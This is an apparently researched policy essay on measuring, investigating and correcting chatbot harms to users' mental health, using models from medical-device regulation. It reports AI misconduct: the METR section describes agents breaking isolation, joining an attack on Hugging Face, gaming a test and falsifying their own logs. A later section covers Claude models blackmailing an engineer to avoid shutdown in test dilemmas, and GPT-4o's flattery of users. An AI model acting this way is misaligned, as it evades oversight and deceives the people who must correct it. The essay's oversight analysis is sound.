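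Even a perfect comparison would measure only the net effect. If a chatbot contributed to 400 suicides and prevented 500, the total would fall by 100. A regulator would still want the developer to fix whatever had gone wrong in the 400, and would need individual reports to find it.

### What psychiatric records show

In the best-known records study, researchers at Aarhus in Denmark searched more than 10 million clinical notes on 53,974 psychiatric patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two assessors read the notes and judged that 38 patients' use of chatbots might have harmed their mental health. Eleven of these cases mainly involved delusions, six suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five eating disorders. Another 32 patients seemed to have used chatbots constructively, for instance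 to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

The 38 cases are 0.07% of the 53,974 patients, but this is not the risk of using a chatbot, because staff didn't routinely ask about chatbot use and nobody knows how many patients used one. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg". He also thinks such notes rose partly because staff became more aware of the technology. The researchers say the study does not establish a direct causal link.

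The OECD's incident monitor omits that caution. Its entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), logs the study itself as an incident, with an AI-generated explanation that chatbot use "has directly led to" worsening conditions and even suicides.

In an American study specifically of psychosis, Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They classified 28 (0.013%) as having psychosis linked with chatbot use, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The Danish figure is higher, but it falls to 0.02% if we count only the 11 patients with delusions.

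*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, a preprint of the Vanderbilt study, also describes two comparison groups. One had 17 psychotic patients whose interactions with AI were neutral, and the other had 28 who had delusions about AI but no documented use of a chatbot. It would be easy to blame a chatbot by mistake in these 28 cases. Of the patients with chatbot-linked psychosis, 61% were in their first episode, compared with 29% of those who only had delusions about AI. In 64% of the linked cases, the chatbot seemed to have made existing symptoms worse, and it rarely seemed to have started them. However, the rating system has not been clinically validated, and all the patients came from one medical centre.

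Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers connect this with the model's tendency to flatter. But the period after the release made up more than half of the study, so about 16 cases would fall there if they were spread evenly over time. Chatbot use also grew, with Mengesha and colleagues estimating that the number of Americans using one each week rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million by December 2025. In addition, the keyword "ChatGPT" identified only 54% of the cases. GPT-4o may well have been more dangerous than other models, but the study can't separate that from growth in use.

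Clinicians' impressions differ. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist, expected a wave of such patients after reading the news, but "the wave never came", according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). A Vanderbilt psychologist told The New York Times of seven patients in a year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026) summarises the newspaper's interviews with more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, whose experiences were overwhelmingly negative. Some of the psychologist's seven patients may be among the 28 in the Vanderbilt study, so adding the figures together could count the same person twice.

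The American Psychological Association surveyed psychologists in April 2026. Among those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 15% said patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions, and 36% said patients were becoming dependent. But 68% said patients felt supported, and 41% said patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills. These are percentages of psychologists, so a psychologist with one deluded patient out of 50 counts toward the 15%. *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports a completion rate of 6.3%, and people with a strong view of chatbots may have been more likely to answer.

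### What trials and surveys add

A randomised trial addresses the question of which came first, the chatbot use or the harm, because chance decides who uses the chatbot. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, using software that blocked access to more than 30 assistants. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state or wider well-being.

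The effect on loneliness persisted two weeks later among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the finding is not limited to people who treat it as a friend. But participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent users.

Another trial found a benefit. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to talk to ChatGPT about their problems, use a therapy chatbot, or do neither for three weeks. Depression scores on one questionnaire fell 0.44 standard deviations more in the ChatGPT group than in the group that did neither. The difference on a second depression questionnaire was small, and neither it nor the differences in anxiety and well-being were statistically significant.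 The comparison was exploratory. Participants also knew which group they were in, so some of the improvement may have come from expecting to feel better.

ChatGPT was running mainly on GPT-4o, the model that the Vanderbilt researchers suspect of worsening psychosis. Both findings could be right, since Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, and a flattering chatbot might cheer up a mildly depressed person while encouraging someone else's delusion.

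The researchers reported no adverse events, but the ChatGPT group had only 60 people. When a study of $n$ people finds no cases of a harm, the true risk could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. For 60 people, that upper limit is 5%, which would be 50 million people among a billion users. Trials of this size can measure average mood but are almost useless for ruling out rare, severe harms.

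Other trials have also had mixed results. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either talked to a companion chatbot daily or played word games. The two groups showed no overall difference in loneliness or relationships. Chatbots built for cognitive behavioural therapy reduced depression but not anxiety in the studies pooled by *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*. Those results may not apply to general-purpose products.

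Surveys reach more people but can't show what caused what. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people, daily users of generative AI had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression, but this could be because depressed people use AI more. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That figure is more directly about chatbot behaviour than a depression score is, but nobody checked the adolescents' answers against their conversations.

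### Estimating exposure and harm separately

If reports of harm double while use triples, the product may be getting safer. Mengesha and colleagues therefore propose estimating exposure and harm separately, then comparing how fast each changes. In their worked example, exposure is the number of conversations in which American users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and harm is the number of those conversations in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

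| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exposure: conversations seeking support** | 4 million | 12 million | about 3 times |
| **Harm: conversations with a bad response** | 2.4 million | 4 million | about 1.7 times |
| **Harm divided by exposure** | 60% | 33% | nearly halved |

They classify this trend as "mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing while harm per conversation is falling. When they allowed for uncertainty in the four estimates, "mitigating" received a weight of 59% and "unclassifiable" 32%.

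The totals are probably far too high because the share of bad responses is based on OpenAI's results on deliberately difficult test conversations. The totals also apply OpenAI's figures to other companies' chatbots. The trend is more believable, because an error that affects both years equally cancels out. The table estimates bad responses rather than injuries, so it can't show whether more or fewer people were harmed.

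Raw counts would have been much more misleading. The researchers found two matching entries for 2024 in the AI Incident Database and 12 for 2025. When they counted the harms described in each entry, the total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries about broad problems, one of them based on OpenAI's own estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. The researchers conclude that measuring a harm this private requires surveys and data from the companies.

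### Looking for harm in logs and health records

The FDA already searches for unreported harm from medicines through its Sentinel system. Insurers and health systems convert their records into a common format but keep them on their own computers. To find out whether a drug raises the risk of stroke, for example, the FDA sends them all the same program. They run it and return summary results, so the agency doesn't need to collect patients' names or full records.

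A regulator could do much the same with chatbot logs. It could send OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a program to count how often each version of their models advised someone to stop an essential medicine, per million conversations about medicines. Because all three would run the same program, none could improve its results by choosing an easier definition. The program would make mistakes, so outside researchers would need to check it against conversations that users had agreed to share.

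Logs are also more reliable than people's own accounts of their use. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, participants who had gone two weeks without AI later reported using it much less than the other group did. But in the ChatGPT usage data that 326 participants shared, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

But logs seldom show what happened to the user, so someone has to link them to hospital or death records to find out. An independent body could receive scrambled identifiers from developers and hospitals, match them, and give researchers a file without names. The file should also leave out the conversation text, which can identify a user by mentioning their employer, brother and diagnosis. It could contain the model version, the hours of use, the number of dangerous answers and any later hospital admissions.

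Linking records without consent would be hard to justify because people tell chatbots private things. Some users seem likely to consent, since about three-quarters of those who answered Zhao and colleagues' follow-up survey shared their usage data, but that data contained no messages and the respondents were paid volunteers. People who are paranoid or ashamed may be both the least likely to agree and the most at risk. Even with a million consenting users, a study could detect only a large effect on suicide, as the earlier table shows. Psychiatric admissions would be easier to study because they are more common.

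Some privacy risk would remain. A leaked file could reveal that someone had been suicidal, and people who feared this might stop confiding in a chatbot or switch to an unmonitored model on their own computer. Publishing only large totals would reduce the risk but could hide a small cluster of injuries. The Danish researchers, for example, could not publish exact numbers for any category with fewer than five patients. Counting dangerous answers inside each company's systems would intrude much less than linking medical records, so a regulator should probably start there and link records only for volunteers.

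## What would a duty to investigate require of a developer?

After a report of harm, a developer would have to save the conditions in which its chatbot gave the answer, test how often they produce the same failure, look for the cause, and check whether other users had the same problem. The pump maker took much the same steps in the Ohio example. Developers could do most of this for chatbots they run themselves, but they would have to start keeping records before they knew anyone had been hurt. Finding the cause would be the hardest step, because nobody can yet fully explain why a language model gave a particular answer.

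### Securing the evidence

After the Ohio patient's overdose, the hospital could lock the pump in a cupboard, and its log and its fault would still be there weeks later. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so there is no unit to lock away, and OpenAI may change it before anyone complains.

In the imaginary Munich epilepsy case, the parents send OpenAI their daughter's conversations with ChatGPT, but these don't show everything that shaped the answers.

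| What the developer must keep | How it could have affected the answer |
|---|---|
| **Model version** | A recent update may have made the model more likely to agree with her |
| **System instructions**, the hidden text that the model receives before the user's message | An instruction to be supportive may have made objections less likely |
| **Memory** from earlier conversations, and any documents or web pages the system looked up | A saved note that she wanted a lower dose may have carried over into later answers |
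| **Safety-filter settings and decisions** | The filter may have missed the answer, or flagged it and let it through |
| **Sampling settings**, which control how randomly the system picks each word | A setting that allows less likely words may have produced an unusual answer |
| **The full log**, with times and any reasoning the model wrote before answering | The order of events may show when the advice became dangerous |

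*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends keeping most of these records for agents, and a chatbot investigation would need them too. The paper shows why system instructions matter with an example from May 2025, when a change to the instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. An investigator who had the model but not the instructions could have spent weeks looking for the cause in the training data.

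*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks this evidence by how quickly it is lost. The complete text that the model received, including hidden instructions and retrieved documents, is usually gone once the model has answered, unless someone logged it. The model and its training data last much longer, but usually only the developer has them.

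They also propose a verifiable, time-stamped record that links each behaviour to the exact model version and settings that produced it. A chatbot developer could do this by attaching a short code to every answer. Millions of answers would share the same version and instructions, so the developer would need to store those only once.

The conversations are harder to keep because they are private. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, for up to two years if they broke its rules, and otherwise as the law required. Bowen Wan's parents sued more than eight months after she died, well beyond a 30-day limit. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) says companies must keep those logs for at least six months. However, general-purpose chatbots rarely count as high-risk.

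*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests keeping complete logs for a default period, then extending it if an incident needs investigation or if the use is risky, such as help with financial decisions. It would be sensible to count advice about stopping an essential medicine as a risky use too. A device maker must keep its file on a reportable event for at least two years, and a chatbot developer could do the same after receiving a complaint.

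### Running the conversation again

When the pump maker's engineers repeat the nurse's steps, the pump runs at the wrong rate again. A chatbot, however, picks its words partly at random, so it may give a dangerous answer one day and a safe answer to the same question the next. The developer already knows from the log that the dangerous answer occurred, and reruns the conversation to find out how often it would occur.

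Suppose the saved conditions produce a dangerous answer 2% of the time. A single rerun would then look fine 98% of the time, and a developer that stopped there would probably report that it could not reproduce the fault. The chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ reruns is

$$1 - 0.98^n,$$

so the developer would need 149 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

Now suppose the developer does 1,000 reruns and gets 20 dangerous answers. The estimated failure rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3% to 3.1%. The developer then removes the memory of earlier conversations, does another 1,000 reruns, and gets four dangerous answers. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 1,000 comparisons, so the memory probably contributed. The developer could test the system instructions, the filter and the previous model version in the same way.

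Even at a 2% failure rate, a user who asks 50 similar questions has about a 64% chance ($1 - 0.98^{50}$) of getting at least one dangerous answer, if the answers are independent. In a real conversation they are not independent, because the model's earlier replies are part of its input. Once it has suggested cutting a dose, it may be more likely to suggest another cut.

Investigators can restart a conversation from any saved point and sample the next answer, but they can't replay months of it, because the user would have replied differently to different answers. A program could simulate the user, but the results would depend on its design. For a harm that develops slowly, it may be more useful to sample answers at many points in the real conversation and see when the failure rate begins to rise.

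### Looking for the cause

The engineers found the faulty code in the pump. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and it may have no equivalent of a faulty line of code. Developers can try to trace an answer to particular training examples or examine activity inside the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise treating the results as indicators, not proof, because in large models these methods are often approximate, depend on assumptions and are difficult for others to reproduce.

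A model's written reasoning can reveal a false assumption, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* warns that the reasoning does not always match how the model reached its answer. Asking the chatbot afterwards why it said something is even less reliable, because that only generates more text.

One possible cause that Dehghantanha and Homayoun list is a model that works exactly as its developer built it but still produces a harmful answer.

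A law could deal with this by accepting a practical explanation of the cause. If removing the memory cuts the failure rate from 2% to 0.4%, the developer can act on that result without understanding the model's inner workings. The developer should also have to explain how the problem got past its staff. For this reason, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, want companies to preserve records of design changes, safeguards and approvals. An investigator looking into OpenAI's overly flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, for example, would want to know what the tests before release had found and who had decided to go ahead. The investigator could learn this from documents and interviews, even if the model's internals didn't explain the failure.

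The remaining step is to look for similar cases. A pump maker does this by searching its complaints. A chatbot developer can also search its logs for users who received nearly the same advice. Complaints would still matter. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were service failures, not injuries to users, but an injury that happens after the conversation should be even harder for a monitor to detect.

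### When the developer does not have the evidence

A user may have deleted the conversation. EU data protection law gives people a right to have personal data erased, except for data that a company is legally required to keep. A chatbot law could therefore require developers to keep some records despite a deletion request, but they would then be storing many people's medical and emotional confidences in case one of those people came to harm. Sidhu and colleagues note that removing names would not fully protect them. Honouring deletions until a complaint arrives, and then preserving only the conversations connected with it, would be less intrusive but would lose some evidence.

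Some business customers have agreements under which OpenAI or Anthropic does not store their data by default. If a clinic had such an agreement and kept no log of its own, nobody could reconstruct what its chatbot had told a patient.

When a deployer builds on another company's model, each may hold only part of the evidence needed to explain a failure. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose assistant, built on another company's model, starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the instructions, logs and stored documents, while the developer has the model and its training data. The firm shows that a suspicious document does not explain the behaviour on its own, and the developer traces the behaviour to corrupted training examples. A regulator with only the outputs could show that the assistant behaves badly but not why. Real evidence would probably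 be messier, but a duty on the developer alone would miss the evidence the deployer holds, so deployers would also need a duty to keep and share their records.

Anyone can run a model with downloadable weights on their own computer, and the developer cannot withdraw copies that people have already saved. This makes testing easier in one respect, because investigators may be able to rerun the exact version years later. But the developer has no log of the conversation and may never hear about the harm. The user, or whoever supplied the software, may also have retrained the model or removed its safeguards. A duty to investigate could reasonably require the original developer to test its published version for the reported fault, but not to explain every altered copy.

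### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

The fullest outside investigation so far concerned autonomous agents, not an injured user. It followed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes its findings and the terms under which it was conducted. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

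No regulator commissioned the investigation. OpenAI and METR agreed on 29 July that it would cover seven questions, the last of which OpenAI had asked to add. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their report on 26 August.

OpenAI first gave the reviewers about 285 selected transcripts. After they pointed out gaps, it increased the total to about 1,300, including the models' written reasoning. They also received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

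The investigators concluded that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The main motive appeared to be learning how the test was scored. Many of the test's tasks were impossible, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. Some agents had also experimented with falsifying records of their own actions. The investigators found this in about 7% of the transcripts, always on a small scale, but could not rule out that they had missed more.

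This last finding complicates any duty to preserve evidence, because an AI system, unlike an infusion pump, could try to edit its own log. METR has since argued that companies should protect the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure. *Beyond Predictable Paths* lists tamper-resistant storage of agents' records among the problems that need more research. The danger is much smaller for a chatbot that can only write text, since it cannot access the log.

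The investigators could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either. Deactivating the model may have been a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the repeated testing that could have shown how often the behaviour occurs. The agreement also excluded similar behaviour during training since May, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR had proposed in July that outside investigators examine root causes in training, and had acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The August report establishes in impressive detail what the agents did, but it would not satisfy a device regulator that wanted to know the cause.

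There was also too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data for an early chart, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. The death of a single chatbot user would usually leave much less to read, but at ten seconds a message, Wan's 270,000 messages would still take one person 750 hours.

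OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the investigation. Wijk and colleagues say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also disclose that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with legal powers would have had less reason to worry.

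### Who should investigate?

Device law makes the manufacturer investigate, and there are good reasons to start with the same rule for chatbots. The developer has the model, the logs and the people who understand them, so it can begin on the day a complaint arrives. It also has to fix the product. And there may be too many cases for anyone else to investigate. The earlier guess of 135 serious reports a week from OpenAI comes to about 7,000 a year. If each took one investigator a week, a government agency would need about 150 investigators for that company alone.

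The objection is that the developer would be judging itself, with lawsuits and its reputation at stake. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that AI companies should not be "allowed to grade their own homework", and that no independent institution would have discovered the summer's hacking incidents if the companies had kept quiet. Hugging Face had a security team that noticed the break-in, but a bereaved family has no such team and may not know which records to ask for.

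Outside review helps only as far as the company allows. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was not an incident investigation, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic could also have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it removed nothing.

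Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* summarises Arnold and Llerena's proposal for a US federal investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. The investigator could compel documents and testimony and hire experts such as METR. To protect developers, it would open an investigation only on clear triggers, limit its inquiry to the incident, and keep certain information confidential. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also sees a use for a safety board that looks for the root causes of significant AI incidents.

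A board separate from the regulator might also learn more. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely succeed at both teaching an industry about its mistakes and punishing those responsible, because people disclose less when they could be fined. An engineer interviewed about a death would probably hold back for the same reason.

An investigation board designed for rogue AI agents might never look at a chatbot user's death. To cover such deaths, its triggers would have to include something like a cluster of similar deaths, or a death in which the family's evidence contradicts the developer's account. GovAI recommends mandatory independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents, which the EU's AI rules do not require. Whether that would cover a single user's death would depend largely on whether "serious" included harm to one person.

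For the other cases, the EU's device rules offer a compromise in which the manufacturer investigates, and a regulator monitors the work and can take over. With a chatbot, the regulator could check the most important result with little effort by having the developer run 1,000 tests on the archived version while the regulator's own staff watched and graded the answers. The regulator would not need to take a copy of the model. If the developer had reported a failure rate of 0.1% and the regulator found 20 failures, chance could not plausibly explain the difference, and the regulator would have good reason to open its own investigation.

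## What would a recall or correction of a language model look like?

A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers can correct it for everyone at once, sometimes within hours, by changing software that users never see. Showing that the change worked is harder. Nobody can recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

### From a new instruction to withdrawal

Suppose a developer confirms that its chatbot sometimes helps people stop an epilepsy drug without seeing a doctor. Its options, from lightest to heaviest, are roughly these:

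| Correction | Speed | Whom it reaches | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New system instruction** | Hours | Users of the developer's own app, but not business customers who write their own instructions | The model may become too cautious, or ignore the instruction late in a long conversation |
| **New filter, or a switch to a safer model** | Days or weeks | Only conversations that a detector flags | False alarms interrupt harmless conversations |
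| **Retraining** | Weeks or months | Everyone who gets the new version | Behaviour that nobody meant to change |
| **Age or feature restriction** | Days, if an age check already exists | The restricted group | Adults mistaken for children lose features, and children mistaken for adults keep them |
| **Return to an earlier version** | About a day | Everyone using the faulty version | The old version's faults come back |
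| **Withdrawal** | Immediate, if the developer gives no notice | Everyone using the model | Users lose something they may depend on |

The figure for returning to an earlier version comes from OpenAI's experience in April 2025, and the other speeds are estimates. OpenAI has used all six kinds of correction. *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (Axios, 2025) reports that in September 2025, a week after Adam Raine's parents sued, the company said it was beginning to send conversations that showed acute distress to a reasoning model. OpenAI said this model followed safety guidelines more consistently. The default model did not change, so a user whose distress went undetected would have noticed no difference.

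A developer can also combine corrections. The pump maker in the Ohio example told nurses not to change the rate during an alarm until they had installed the new software. A chatbot developer could similarly add an instruction on the first day and retrain the model over the following weeks.

### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 and gave an unusually full account of this correction in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings probably added to the flattery, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

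The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. The company trusted the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

A trial that measures whether users like the answers is a poor way to detect flattery, because users may like being flattered. Patients' comfort is a similarly poor measure of whether a morphine pump is delivering a safe dose.

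The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend. Users widely reported excessive flattery, and even support for delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). By Sunday OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems.

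The episode lasted about five days, which is very fast by device-recall standards. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a very large number of people could have used the faulty version over that weekend.

Afterwards OpenAI began adding tests for flattery to its release process. It promised that problems with a model's personality or reliability could block a release even if user trials went well. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations; it had not announced the April update in advance because it expected users to notice little change. Device law requires corrective actions of this kind, which address the testing that missed the fault as well as the fault itself. A device maker would also have to document them for inspectors.

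The reversal did not make GPT-4o safe. Raine had died on 11 April, two weeks before the update, so the version that OpenAI restored was probably the one he had been using. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. But a regulator shouldn't close a case just because the developer has restored an earlier version, which may also have faults.

### When withdrawal hurts

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but reversed the decision within 24 hours after paying customers protested, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model on 13 February. It said that newer models had improved and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but did not mention safety.

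Some of those users were very attached to the model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the backlash, quotes one user who called their companion "Rui" and believed he could not exist without GPT-4o. Another said the model had saved them from anxiety and depression. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had cried all morning after the August switch. Researchers selected these comments, so they don't show how common such distress was or whether anyone became ill.

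*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can influence them so strongly that they resist its removal. The protests may therefore be evidence of a safety problem. Withdrawing the model could still do harm, because someone who uses a chatbot in place of a therapist could be in most danger in the week it disappears.

Death counts alone could not show whether retiring GPT-4o did more harm than good. If 0.1% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users depended on the model, that would be 900,000 people. At the world suicide rate used earlier, about seven of them would die by suicide in an average month even if the model had stayed available. By the earlier formula for detecting excess deaths, a study would probably detect an effect only if the retirement roughly doubled that number.

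Removing a medical device can be dangerous, so the law bars the FDA from ordering a pump out of hospitals if the agency decides that removal would be riskier than leaving it there. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of device regulators, lists "sunsetting", or planned retirement, as a stage in the life of an AI device.

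A chatbot law could also require a retirement plan. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice, while business customers got about three months before one variant of GPT-4o closed, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. Users who were attached to the model arguably needed the longer notice more. The developer could also withdraw the model from a few users at a time and pause if more of them than expected showed signs of crisis. If the model was giving lethal advice about medicines, the developer could block that subject immediately and retire the model gradually.

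The retirement was also incomplete, because other versions of GPT-4o stayed available to businesses through OpenAI's API, which lets them build products on its models, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own replacements. If a developer withdraws a model because it is dangerous, the withdrawal should cover products that other businesses have built on it as well as the developer's own app.

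### Did the correction work?

A device maker must check whether its correction worked. OpenAI has published several measurements of one attempted correction, an October 2025 update to GPT-5 meant to improve its answers to users in distress. The table shows the fall in unsatisfactory answers. The first column is calculated from OpenAI's reported test scores.

| Type of conversation | Automated tests | Estimate from real conversations | Clinicians' ratings |
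|---|---|---|---|
| **Psychosis or mania** | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| **Suicide and self-harm** | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| **Emotional reliance** | 94% | about 80% | 42% |

Every figure points to an improvement, but its size varies a lot, partly because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with an earlier GPT-5. The automated tests may also favour the new model. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. Such tests help check whether known failures have stopped, but they are much less likely to reveal a question that the old model answered safely and the new one does not.

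In May 2026 OpenAI reported progress with harms that develop slowly. ChatGPT can now use short "safety summaries" of earlier conversations to recognise a risk that no single conversation would reveal. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) says that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% in internal tests, but it gives no starting rate. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, and the first would leave four times as many unsafe responses. The work so far covers self-harm and violence, so it might not have helped Bowen Wan, who was asking about the dose of a medicine.

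Experiments at Anthropic show how a correction can pass its test without fixing the wider problem. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied older Claude models that sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more data to about 1%.

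But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky, because it can make bad behaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer in general. They had more success training the model to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas. That training matched the best result on the original test with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better in the audits.

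A chatbot developer could make the same mistake after a death. It might retrain its model on the victim's conversation and many like it, then show the regulator that the model no longer gives the fatal advice about epilepsy drugs. But the model might still tell someone with diabetes to stop taking insulin.

This difficulty seems to be general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often carries over poorly to new situations, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading its written reasoning may become a less reliable way to check a correction.

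A correction that works on one model may also fail on its successor. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models given identical alignment training developed different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave. A developer should therefore repeat its checks on each new version.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides more encouraging evidence. In the study, AI agents devised training methods against ten known failures, including flattery and deception. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in audits lasting several turns, and on larger models. However, all ten failures already had public tests. Advice about stopping a medicine could be tested in much the same way, but unhealthy dependence that builds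 up over a year would be harder to test.

A regulator should therefore write new test questions that the developer has not seen, including some about related subjects such as other essential medicines, rather than accept a good score on the cases that prompted the correction. If the corrected model gave no dangerous answers in 3,000 independent tests, the regulator could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 0.1%. Over ten million similar conversations, a rate just under that limit would produce nearly 10,000 dangerous answers, so the developer would have to keep sampling real conversations after the release.

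### Agreeing on changes in advance

Device regulators already have to deal with software that changes often. Solaiman (2025), in *From Bench to Bedside*, notes that device rules have typically covered "locked" algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input. The FDA handles changes through predetermined change control plans, in which a company describes future changes and the agency reviews them before the company makes them. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, describes the plan's three parts.

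Suppose the FDA is reviewing a chatbot that advises patients about epilepsy drugs. In the description of modifications, the company says it will retrain the model every three months on new information about drug interactions. The modification protocol sets out how it will do this and what each version must achieve in testing, such as giving fewer than one dangerous answer per 1,000 questions. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

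If a new version follows the plan and passes, the company can release it without another FDA review. If it fails, or if the company wants to add something outside the plan, such as doses for children, the company must work out whether it needs a new application. The plans are optional and cover only changes that would otherwise need FDA review.

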